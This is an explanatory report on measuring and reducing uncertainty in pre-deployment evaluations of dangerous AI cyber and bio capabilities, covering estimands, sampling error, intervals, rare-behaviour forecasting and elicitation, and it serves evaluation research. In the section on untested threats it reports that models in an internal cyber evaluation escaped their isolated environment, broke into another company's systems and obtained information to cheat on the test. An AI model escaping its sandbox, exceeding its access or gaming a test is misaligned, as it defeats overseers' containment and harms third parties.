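# Uncertainty in pre-deployment evaluations of dangerous AI capabilities: its sources and how to reduce them

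## What a dangerous-capability evaluation estimates and where its uncertainty enters

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help people do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or developing a biological weapon. Developers run these tests before releasing a model. Government bodies also run them, including the UK's AI Security Institute, which has tracked the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023. The results inform decisions about safeguards, access and release.

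*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, explains how developers connect tests to decisions. A developer sets capability thresholds in advance by naming the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without safeguards. Evaluators then look for evidence that a model has reached one of these thresholds. They may compare the model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe, or test for a single skill whose absence holds attackers back, such as laboratory technique. The most direct method is to simulate a large part of an attack from end to end.

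### From attempts to a decision

In spring 2026 the AI Security Institute ran a simulation of this kind on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. The task, called The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on an imitation corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The Institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. The model worked through a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, keeps its state and turns its outputs into actions. It had ten attempts, where an attempt is one run of a model on one task. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. The Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the whole attack in 3 of the 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

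Inferring capability from that score requires an argument. The Institute concluded that Mythos Preview is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended enterprise systems on its own once someone has gained access to the network. These qualifications reflect the test conditions. The simulated network had no active defenders and little defensive tooling, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms, so the Institute declined to say whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

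A threshold may be defined in quite different terms. OpenAI places a model at its "Critical" cyber level if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI applies this threshold to its own models and not to Anthropic's, but it is useful for comparison. Even ten complete runs through The Last Ones would not show that a model had crossed it, because the network is not hardened. Someone has to judge how far success against an undefended network predicts success against a defended one, and the uncertainty of that judgement is part of the estimate's uncertainty, although the score does not include it.

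The decision is the last step in the chain. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to have sufficient safeguards while developing such a model, even if it has no plans to release the model. OpenAI also restricted access to Astra's strongest cyber functions, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

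Some evaluators go further and use capability to estimate risk. For this they need a threat model, which describes who would attack whom, by what route and with what resources. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, argues that a capability is dangerous only relative to a particular actor and a particular path to harm. A model that can take over a small network adds a lot to what a novice could do, but perhaps little to what a state's hackers already do.

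### What the score is an estimate of

An evaluation's estimand is the exact quantity it is meant to estimate, as distinct from the score it produces. The result of 3 in 10 could be used to estimate several quantities, and their values differ.

The best single estimate from the ten attempts is that the same version of Mythos Preview, with the same scaffold and token limit, has a 30% chance of completing The Last Ones on another attempt. But attempts on that one network, however many, provide little evidence about the model's success rate on similar networks. The Institute had one other simulated network, Cooling Tower, built around the technology that controls industrial equipment, and this version of the model never completed it. The unweighted average success rate across the two would be 15%, but two networks are a small sample of those that attackers encounter.

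A security official may care about neither figure and instead want to know the best result a skilled attacker could get. The attacker can improve the scaffold, spend more, and try again. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. On a real network the first failures might alert the defenders, so the 83% figure does not carry over directly either. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance evaluators measure and the best a relevant user could obtain.

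A fully stated estimand is long because it includes the conditions of the test. For example, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, given the Institute's own set-up, 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks that resemble those in the Institute's collection. Dropping the token limit or the condition about similar tasks would make this a much broader claim based on the same data.

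Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that a score is evidence of capability only under some theory of what being capable means, and that most evaluators leave theirs unstated. Even averaging over all tasks relies on such a theory, because it treats every task as equally informative. Item response theory, a family of models from educational testing, accounts for how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong from weak candidates, so two AI models with the same average can receive different estimates of ability.

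### Random error, bias and three sources of uncertainty

The simplest theory in Jo and Wilson's account is classical test theory, which dates from the early twentieth century:

*observed score = true score + random error*

The random error averages zero, so the mean of many repeated measurements approaches the true score. Jo and Wilson argue that AI systems break this assumption. The wording of a task, the settings of the model and the surrounding context shift scores systematically, and they add a term for each:

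*observed score = true score + effect of wording + effect of settings + effect of context + random error*

Repeating the evaluation shrinks only the last term. The AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. A thousand attempts at the lower limit would fix the 5% to within about one and a half percentage points, but it would still be 25 points too low as an estimate of what the model can do with 50 million tokens. Biases can also run in different directions. On The Last Ones, the token limit probably lowered the score, while the absence of defenders made the task easier than a real intrusion, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel.

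Sampling error arises because evaluators observe only some tasks and some attempts. If Mythos Preview's true success rate on The Last Ones is 30%, ten new attempts would include at most one success about 15% of the time, and five or more about as often. More attempts would reduce this error, and testing on more networks would reduce the error in estimating the model's success rate on networks in general.

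Design uncertainty, also called structural uncertainty, concerns how the estimate would change under other defensible choices of tasks, tools, budget, scoring or statistical model. For example, results on The Last Ones depend on whether scoring counts steps or complete attacks. Mythos Preview completed 69% of the steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 50%. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 30% of attempts, and Opus 4.6 in none. Counting steps is better for tracking a trend because it shows improvement before any model finishes, but an official worried about full network takeover has good reason to prefer counting complete attacks.

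Input uncertainty, also called parametric uncertainty, is uncertainty about the estimated numbers that go into a calculation. One such number is the 20 hours that skilled people are estimated to need for The Last Ones. If they actually need 10 hours, or 40, then the statement "the model can carry out a 20-hour attack" is wrong, even though the results of the model's ten attempts are the same. The AI Security Institute timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks in its collection of smaller cyber tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. A risk calculation needs further inputs, such as the number of people who would attempt an attack.

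### The token budget as a borderline case

The line between design and input is not always sharp. The Institute's limit of 2.5 million tokens on its smaller tasks is a design choice. The Institute accepts that the limit understates what models can do so that it can compare results across models and years. The limit becomes an input when it represents what an attacker would spend. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators report performance over a range of budgets, because results at the high end are relevant to well-resourced attackers and results at the low end to misuse by people with less money.

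With such a curve, an analyst can treat the budget as an input explicitly:

*expected success rate = sum over budgets of (share of attackers who spend that budget × success rate at that budget)*

The hypothetical model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If one attacker in ten uses 50 million tokens and the rest use 2 million, the expected success rate is 7.5%; if half use 50 million, it is 17.5%. The evaluator can measure the two success rates but has to use other evidence to estimate what share of attackers would use each amount. In the AI Security Institute's tests, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average and always less than $60, so cost alone would hardly limit an attacker to a few million tokens.

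Nuclear regulators faced this classification problem long before AI evaluators did. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017; US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, NUREG-1855) covers probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which calculates how often a reactor accident is likely to happen. It first separates the randomness of events, such as whether a pump fails on a given day, from uncertainty in the analysts' knowledge. A single attempt at The Last Ones is random in the same way, since it may succeed or fail even when the success rate is known exactly. The guidance then divides uncertainty in the analysts' knowledge into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty.

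Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the values used in the calculation, and it corresponds closely to input uncertainty. It also includes part of what AI evaluators call sampling error, because a failure rate estimated from a handful of failures is an uncertain parameter. Model uncertainty arises when the plant can be represented in several ways and none is clearly more correct. Its closest counterpart in AI evaluation is design uncertainty. Drouin and colleagues concede that it is debatable whether a precise line separates parameter uncertainty from model uncertainty, since changing a parameter can amount to slightly changing the form of the model.

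Analysts distinguish parameter uncertainty from model uncertainty because they handle the two differently. They give an uncertain parameter a probability distribution and carry it through the calculation. For an uncertain model, they usually change the assumption and check whether the result changes enough to affect the decision. The token budget can be treated either way. An evaluator with evidence about how much attackers spend can average over that spending, but without such evidence, it is better to show the result at several budgets than to invent a distribution and report the average as a finding.

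### Threats that nobody tested

Completeness uncertainty comes from contributors to risk that the analysis leaves out. Drouin and colleagues distinguish omissions the analysts know about from those they do not. Operators who know that their plant's risk analysis omits earthquakes can extend it, or use a deliberately pessimistic calculation to show that earthquakes add little risk. Neither remedy works for a failure mechanism that nobody has recognised, so the regulator relies on other protections, such as safety margins.

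In a dangerous-capability evaluation, completeness uncertainty covers the threats that nobody thought to test. Some omissions are already known, such as the lack of defenders in The Last Ones, and the Institute plans simulated networks with active monitoring and real-time response. Researchers sometimes discover other omissions by accident. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one AI model saved time and money by using the progress another model had made in an earlier intrusion. A test that starts every attempt on a fresh network cannot detect this. In a more serious case, the most consequential hacking in an evaluation took place outside its tasks. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, where they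 obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

No number of further attempts on the existing tasks reduces this kind of uncertainty, and a confidence interval around the score leaves it out altogether. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, make it the first of three assumptions that an evaluator must defend before concluding that an existing model lacks dangerous capabilities:

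- **Threat coverage.** The evaluators have considered all the relevant ways in which the model could cause harm.
- **Proxy validity.** A model that fails the test task cannot succeed at the real, more complex harmful task.
- **Adequate elicitation.** The evaluators have drawn out the model's full relevant abilities through prompts, tools, computing power or further training.

They add seven assumptions for the harder case where a developer uses today's tests to argue that future models will be safe. Three extend the list above, requiring evaluators to foresee the threats new models will bring, choose valid tests for the precursor abilities that serve as warning signs, and elicit those abilities fully. The precursors must also be necessary for the dangerous capability and appear early enough for someone to act. Finally, evaluators must track everything that drives progress and forecast accurately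 from it.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers could perhaps justify the three assumptions about existing models when the danger is human misuse, because experts can study what malicious people can do. They see no clear way to justify the assumptions when the danger is a model acting on its own, because it might find ways to cause harm that no human has considered.

### Why a failed task is weaker evidence than a solved one

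Barnett and Thiergart describe the usual procedure in four steps: identify threats, design proxy tasks, try to get the model to perform them, and take protective action if it succeeds. The procedure has no step for a model that fails, but they write that in practice people assume such a model is unlikely to be dangerous and is safe to deploy.

One success on a sound task proves that the model can do that task, but a failure proves only that it did not succeed under the conditions of the test. To show that the model cannot do the task, evaluators would have to rule out success with every prompt, scaffold and budget that an attacker might use. Mythos Preview, for example, failed to complete Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in ordinary office-computing sections of the network, so the AI Security Institute warned that the result did not necessarily show weakness against industrial systems. An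 attacker who already had access to the industrial side would not have needed those sections, so the test was not a valid proxy, in Barnett and Thiergart's sense, for the ability to attack industrial systems.

The caution soon proved right when the AI Security Institute tested a newer version of the same model, which completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. A model can also fail solely because its token budget is too small. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the Institute's six longest small tasks on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens, and the sixth on every attempt once the Institute removed the limit. McFadyen and colleagues found that the success rates of all ten models tested on a set of 71 hacking challenges were still rising at 50 million tokens, the highest budget tried.

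A success is stronger evidence that a model has an ability than a failure is that it lacks one. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a skilled attacker could or could not get a model to carry out some attack, and that the test would bring out the ability, if it exists, 60% of the time. A success would show that the ability exists, unless the task was faulty. A failure would lower the probability that it exists only from 50% to 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or about 29%. If the test would bring out the ability 95% of the time, a failure would lower that probability to just under 5%.

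How much a failure counts for thus depends on the chance that the test would have revealed the capability if the model had it, which the score does not include. Barnett and Thiergart hold that nobody should draw conclusions beyond the specific tests without justified assumptions. Taken strictly, that would make most negative results useless for release decisions, because they also believe that many of the assumptions cannot currently be well justified. It seems more workable to ask evaluators to estimate the chance of a miss and defend the estimate, even roughly. If their estimate is not low, they can report at most that they cannot rule out the capability, as OpenAI did for Astra in August 2026, before further tests.

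## Sampling error from limited tasks and attempts

Sampling error is the easiest part of an evaluation's uncertainty to calculate. More data reduces it, but the size of the reduction depends on whether evaluators add new tasks or more attempts at the same tasks.

### The variance of an average score

Suppose evaluators draw n tasks independently from a larger population of tasks, and a model attempts each one K times. Every task has an underlying success rate, which is the share of attempts the model would complete if it could keep trying forever. The score on a task can differ from the population average because the task is unusually easy or hard, or because the K attempts went unusually well or badly. The first deviation has a variance equal to the variance of success rates between tasks. The second has a variance equal to that of a single attempt on the task, divided by K. The two deviations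 are uncorrelated, so their variances add, and averaging over n independent tasks divides the total by n:

*variance of the mean score = (variance between tasks + mean variance within tasks ÷ K) ÷ n*

Miller (2024) set out this formula for language-model evaluations in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the mean score and the population average.

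If a model succeeds on 30% of attempts on average, the variance of one attempt at a randomly chosen pass-or-fail task is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If success rates vary across tasks with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, differences between tasks account for 0.1225 of that variance, and the remaining 0.0875 comes from variation between attempts at the same task.

| Design | Total attempts | Standard error |
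|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks, 1 attempt each | 40 | 0.072 |
| 40 tasks, 5 attempts each | 200 | 0.059 |
| 40 tasks, unlimited attempts | unlimited | 0.055 |
| 80 tasks, 1 attempt each | 80 | 0.051 |
| 200 tasks, 1 attempt each | 200 | 0.032 |

More attempts on the same 40 tasks cannot bring the standard error below 0.055, because those tasks may be easier or harder on average than the wider population of tasks. Attempting 80 tasks once each gives a standard error below 0.055 with fewer than half the attempts of the five-attempt design. Miller advises against adding more attempts once the within-task variance divided by K, the number of attempts per task, is small compared with the variance between tasks.

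To calculate the standard error correctly, the evaluator first averages the attempts on each of the 40 tasks, then uses the spread of those 40 averages. A common mistake is to pool all 200 attempts and treat them as independent. That gives a standard error of 0.032, which would be correct for 200 different tasks, and a margin of about 6 percentage points either side of the score when the real margin is about 12.

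Miller also warns against reducing the noise by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its outputs are. He gives the example of true-or-false questions on which a model's success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong. This removes the variance within questions but triples the variance between them, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated attempts can no longer reduce the noise.

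The formula treats the tasks as a random sample, but evaluators of dangerous capabilities write or select their tasks. The standard error therefore applies to a hypothetical population of similar tasks and doesn't measure how closely real attacks resemble that population. Evaluators who also vary the scaffold can add a variance term for it.

### Performance on the benchmark or on tasks like it

Whether the error should include the variance between tasks depends on the quantity being estimated. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3), distinguishes two such quantities. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance on all the potential questions similar to those in the benchmark.

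Benchmark accuracy treats the tasks as fixed, so only the variance within tasks contributes to its standard error. With five attempts on each of the 40 tasks, that standard error is 0.021, compared with 0.059 for generalized accuracy. The pooled figure of 0.032 is wrong for both. Benchmark accuracy suits an evaluator who wants to know whether a model beats its predecessor on the same suite. A release decision usually depends on generalized accuracy, because attackers are not limited to the tasks in the suite.

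Keller and colleagues compared three estimators, using results from 22 models on three general benchmarks. The first is a simple average over all questions, with a standard error calculated from the spread of results across questions. The second, which they call regression-free, also works from averages but uses repeated trials on each question. The third is a generalized linear mixed model, a form of regression that estimates the models' abilities and the questions' difficulties together.

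NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, gives results for GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The estimators gave similar scores but different intervals. For benchmark accuracy, the simple average gave intervals much wider than necessary because it counted differences between questions as error. For generalized accuracy, its intervals were valid but the widest, followed by the regression-free intervals and then the mixed model's. Some pairs of AI models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

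The mixed model is more precise because it makes more assumptions, which evaluators can partly check against the data. It is less clear how much it would help with a few dozen dangerous-capability tasks. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, points out that such models are hard to fit to small samples. Arawjo also notes that Keller and colleagues acknowledge that very small benchmarks limit the usefulness of any frequentist method.

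The mixed model also separates variance between questions from variance between attempts at the same question, which helps evaluators decide whether to add questions or attempts. In NIST's example, a set of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two general reasoning tests. On word problems about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but varied more from question to question. On questions about whether an argument is logically valid, they were less consistent on each question and varied less between questions. More attempts would therefore reduce uncertainty more on the logic test, and more questions would reduce it more on the table test.

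### Tasks that share a source

Tasks are often not independent. If evaluators write five tasks around one network or one laboratory protocol, a model that fails the first is more likely to fail the others. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add the covariance between related questions to the variance. The clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, and nearly twice the ordinary one on a mathematics test that repeats the same questions in several languages.

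Survey statisticians summarise the loss as a design effect, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance:

*design effect = 1 + (tasks per source − 1) × correlation between tasks from the same source*

Suppose the 40 tasks come from eight networks, with five tasks on each, and single attempts at two tasks on the same network have a correlation of 0.3. The design effect is then 2.2, which raises the standard error for one attempt per task from 0.072 to 0.107. The 40 tasks give about as much information as 18 independent ones. Repeated attempts are a special case in which the attempts are grouped by task. Attempts at the same task in the earlier example have a correlation of 0.1225 ÷ 0.21, or 0.58, so 200 attempts on 40 tasks give only as much information as 60 independent attempts.

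Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how drawing tasks from fewer sources affects sampling error on two general benchmarks. GSM-Symbolic generates many variants of each mathematics problem from a template. The standard deviation of a model's score was 2.7 percentage points when 100 problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. 95% intervals that ignored the templates were about equally wide in both cases, and with 10 templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software repositories, where 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as precise a score as 26 tasks chosen at random.

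Clustered methods are unreliable when there are only a few clusters. When Qiu resampled whole repositories to calculate nominal 95% intervals, the intervals contained the true score 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one. He instead estimates the correlation from earlier systems' results on the same benchmark, which on SWE-bench worked nearly as well with as few as three earlier systems as with ten. This works because the earlier results cover many repositories. It would not help much with the AI Security Institute's two simulated networks, because earlier models were tested on at most those two.

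### Comparing one model with another

A developer may want to show that a new model is no more capable than an older one it has already judged safe. If both models attempted the same tasks, the analyst can subtract one model's score from the other's on each task and calculate the standard error of the average difference. Tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, and subtracting the scores cancels out that shared difficulty. Miller notes that this improves precision without further testing.

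Suppose both models have the variances in the earlier example, each attempts the same 40 tasks five times, and their success rates across tasks have a correlation of 0.5. Accounting for the pairing reduces the standard error of the difference from 0.084 to 0.063, and the smallest observed difference that would count as statistically significant from about 16 percentage points to about 12. Even then, a suite of this size could easily miss a real improvement of 5 or 10 points. "No significant difference from the older model" is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the evaluator also reports how large an increase is consistent with the data.

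Comparing more models makes it more likely that at least two will appear to differ by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally capable models answering 400 questions. When all six pairs were tested at the usual 5% level, at least one pair appeared to differ in 19% of simulations. The Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows, reduced that to about 4%. In real results from six small models on a general knowledge benchmark, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three did afterwards.

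Such corrections prevent false claims that one model is better but make real increases harder to detect. Evaluators who mainly worry about missing a dangerous improvement therefore have reason to report both the corrected and uncorrected intervals.

### Intervals for small counts

The usual 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. Miller recommends this interval for evaluations with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that it fails on the small, specialised evaluations that are becoming common. They simulated 80,000 sets of results with known true success rates and between 3 and 100 questions each. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the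 time.

The problem is most obvious when a model scores 0% or 100%. If a model fails every task, its estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if the evaluator knew that the model could never succeed. The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed results, gives the same interval because resampling a set of failures produces only failures.

For a single success rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, which stays between 0% and 100%, or a Bayesian interval that initially treats all success rates as equally likely. They consider the exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval too wide in practice, though it guarantees at least the stated coverage at any sample size. All three intervals assume that results are independent. When questions were clustered, only a Bayesian model of the clusters gave the right coverage across the sample sizes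 they tried.

The AI Security Institute's results on The Last Ones show how wide the intervals can be. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, which gives an exact 95% interval for the success rate of about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, three or more successes in ten attempts would occur only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 65%, three or fewer would be equally rare. The Wilson interval is slightly narrower, at 11% to 60%. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 results, but for a single success rate, a wide interval seems better than none, because a reader who sees only "3 out of 10" may take 30% as the true rate.

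The exact interval for the later version's 6 successes in 10 attempts is 26% to 88%. The number of successes doubled, but these data do not establish that the model improved. If the two versions were equally good and their nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts, a split at least as uneven as three and six would occur about 37% of the time. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, evaluators would need more than 40 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

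Other evidence does favour the later version. It also completed the Institute's second network, which the first version had failed to do, and the research institute Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, describes it as much stronger than the first. It is reasonable to conclude from all this evidence that the model improved, but the counts on The Last Ones add little support.

Equal success counts are just as inconclusive. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The first version of Mythos Preview had the same count, but the two models' true success rates could differ by more than 30 percentage points in either direction.

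The AI Security Institute also plotted the average number of steps each model completed, with shading from the lowest to the highest attempt. Readers could mistake that shading for a confidence interval, but the shaded range tends to widen as evaluators add attempts, while a confidence interval for the average narrows.

### What zero successes allow

When a model fails every attempt, the evaluator can still calculate an upper bound on its success rate. If the true rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

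*upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

If a model fails all 40 attempts, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its success rate is 7.2%. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval would be 8.8%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts approximates the one-sided bound, giving 7.5% here. To bring the one-sided bound down to 1%, evaluators would need 299 failures and no successes.

Before Mythos Preview, no model had completed The Last Ones. But the Institute gave Claude Opus 4.6 only ten attempts, so the upper bound on its success rate is 26%. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 and some other models only five attempts at the full limit of 100 million tokens, so their upper bound is 45%. These earlier models may therefore have had some chance of completing the attack.

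Even the 7.2% bound may not be reassuring, because an attacker who succeeds at that rate would have a 78% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts. Evaluators should therefore decide in advance what success rate would be tolerable given how many attempts an attacker could make, and plan enough test attempts to check whether the true rate exceeds it.

The bound also depends on how the 40 failures arose. If they came from 40 attempts at one task, the bound applies only to the success rate on that task. If they came from 40 independent tasks, it applies to the average success rate over similar tasks, and a model could still succeed every time on one task in 20. If they came from eight tasks with five attempts each, the bound could be much weaker. In the extreme case, where a model either always or never completes a given task, the repeated attempts add no information, and eight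 failed tasks give an upper bound of 31%.

The variation between tasks also determines how much an attacker gains by retrying. A model with a 30% chance of success on every task would complete about 83% of tasks within five attempts. A model that always completes 30% of tasks and never completes the rest would stay at 30%. An evaluator who reports only the average success rate cannot tell these models apart. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate the distribution of success rates across a benchmark, and predicts results over many attempts from that distribution. With five trials per task, its predictions tracked a reference based on 80 trials per task. These results come from general benchmarks, and such a method would have much less information to use on a suite where a model has never succeeded.

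### Behaviours too rare to appear in testing

Some dangerous outputs are too rare to appear in a test of any practical size, but might appear when millions of people use the model. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of drawing out harmful instructions, a test of 1,000 queries will miss the problem 99.9% of the time. Across a million queries, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

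In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate such risks from tests in which the model never misbehaves. They start with each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the query will elicit the behaviour. A query that the model refuses every time in a small test may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000. Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so they predict the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

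Their method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They rank the test queries by elicitation probability, fit a line to the ten highest after a double-logarithmic transformation, and extend the line. In effect, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the negative exponent of the highest probability by the same proportion. Suppose the highest probability is typically 10⁻⁶ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is about 10⁻²·⁷, or one in 470, for 10,000 queries and about one in 60 for 100,000.

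Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts were far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries, including the many harmless ones. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. A smaller and more realistic test sampled whole answers and checked them for a key term. In that test, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether any query's probability of producing the term would exceed one half.

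Small probabilities take many samples to measure, because a one-in-a-million output appears about once in a million samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to reduce the number needed. The evaluator steers the model to produce the harmful behaviour more often, then weights each output to correct for the steering. This gives a better estimate for a query the evaluator already has, but it does not reveal which queries users will send. It also does not make forecasting practical for long attacks, because a single attempt can use 100 million tokens and evaluators could hardly repeat hundreds of different prompts many times each.

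The extrapolation requires test and deployment queries to come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption but did not test what happens when it fails. They suggest drawing test queries from past usage or a small trial release, which seems reasonable for accidental harm from ordinary users. This is much less reliable for deliberate misuse, because attackers study a model's refusals and change their approach. If someone discovers a new kind of prompt that defeats the safeguards, a line fitted to the ten most successful old prompts cannot predict how well the new one will work.

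The forecast also assumes that the trend among the highest observed probabilities continues beyond them. The experiments tested this assumption for up to a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. Forecasting for a model that answers billions of queries would require extrapolating further from the same test sets. The upper bound from zero successes does not assume any trend, but it too applies only to attempts similar to those in the test.

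## Elicitation: tools, prompting and compute budget

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. A model that fails 40 attempts with one prompt and no tools might succeed with a better prompt or a debugger. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the usual methods: prompts that encourage planning, access to tools, choosing the best of several answers, and scaffolds in which one or more copies of the model plan, act and criticise the results. It cites research in which such methods improved performance as much as increasing training compute five- to twentyfold would.

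### Prompting and tools

In 2024 Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that includes tests of whether a model can exploit memory flaws in small programs. The model was given a program's source code and had to reply with a single input that would exploit the flaw, without writing out any reasoning. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05 out of 1 on the buffer overflow tests, where an oversized input overwrites neighbouring memory. CyberSecEval 2 concluded that language models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence.

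Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security research team, repeated the tests with a scaffold that let the model reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts, use a debugger and check whether its answer worked. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose to 1.00. Critics of weak elicitation often cite this increase "from 5% to 100%", but the comparison changes both the tools and the number of attempts. The two effects can be separated because Glazunov and Brand also repeated the original prompt up to 20 times.

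| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | With tools, 1 attempt | With tools, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |

The tools accounted for most of GPT-4 Turbo's improvement, but they hardly helped the two weaker models when each had only one attempt. Glazunov and Brand suggest that a model needs a certain level of ability before it can coordinate so many tools.

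The wording of the prompt also affected scores. Neither prompt told the model that the program contained a vulnerability to exploit. After reading the attempts, Glazunov and Brand added one sentence saying that it did, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. Such a sentence adds almost nothing to the cost of a run, but it takes time to work out that the model needs it.

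GPT-4 Turbo's perfect score on these tests does not show that it was a dangerous hacker, because every program contained a flaw and the model always knew how to reach it. Glazunov and Brand also used a harder set of memory tests, from which they removed an unintended shortcut. On that set, the score rose only from 0.12 to 0.55.

### How much the choice of scaffold matters

Evaluators can get very different scores from the same model. RE-Bench is a set of research-engineering tasks from METR, an organisation that measures how well AI systems can work on their own. On a subset of these tasks, Anthropic measured a score of 0.21 for the model often called Claude Sonnet 3.6, although METR had earlier measured 0.51. Anthropic's next model scored 0.24 in Anthropic's run, so the gap between evaluators was ten times the gap between models. Readers cannot tell from the scores alone whether the scaffold,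 the budget or the number of attempts caused the gap between evaluators.

Controlled comparisons hold more of these conditions fixed. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a general benchmark that requires web research and file reading. The simplest scaffold, ReAct, has the model act, look at the result and act again. The second divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third has the model write a complete plan before carrying it out. Each model made three attempts at each question.

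The largest difference was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where it scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. These figures exclude attempts interrupted by a software fault at the provider. If those attempts count as failures, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds falls from 28 points to 14. Excluding them could exaggerate the gap, because the fault occurred when the model failed to fetch a web page, which may happen more often on difficult questions. ReAct also had a different web tool and no text editor, so the scaffold's structure may not explain the whole difference. Starace switched off the models' built-in reasoning, which may have made a separate planning step unusually valuable.

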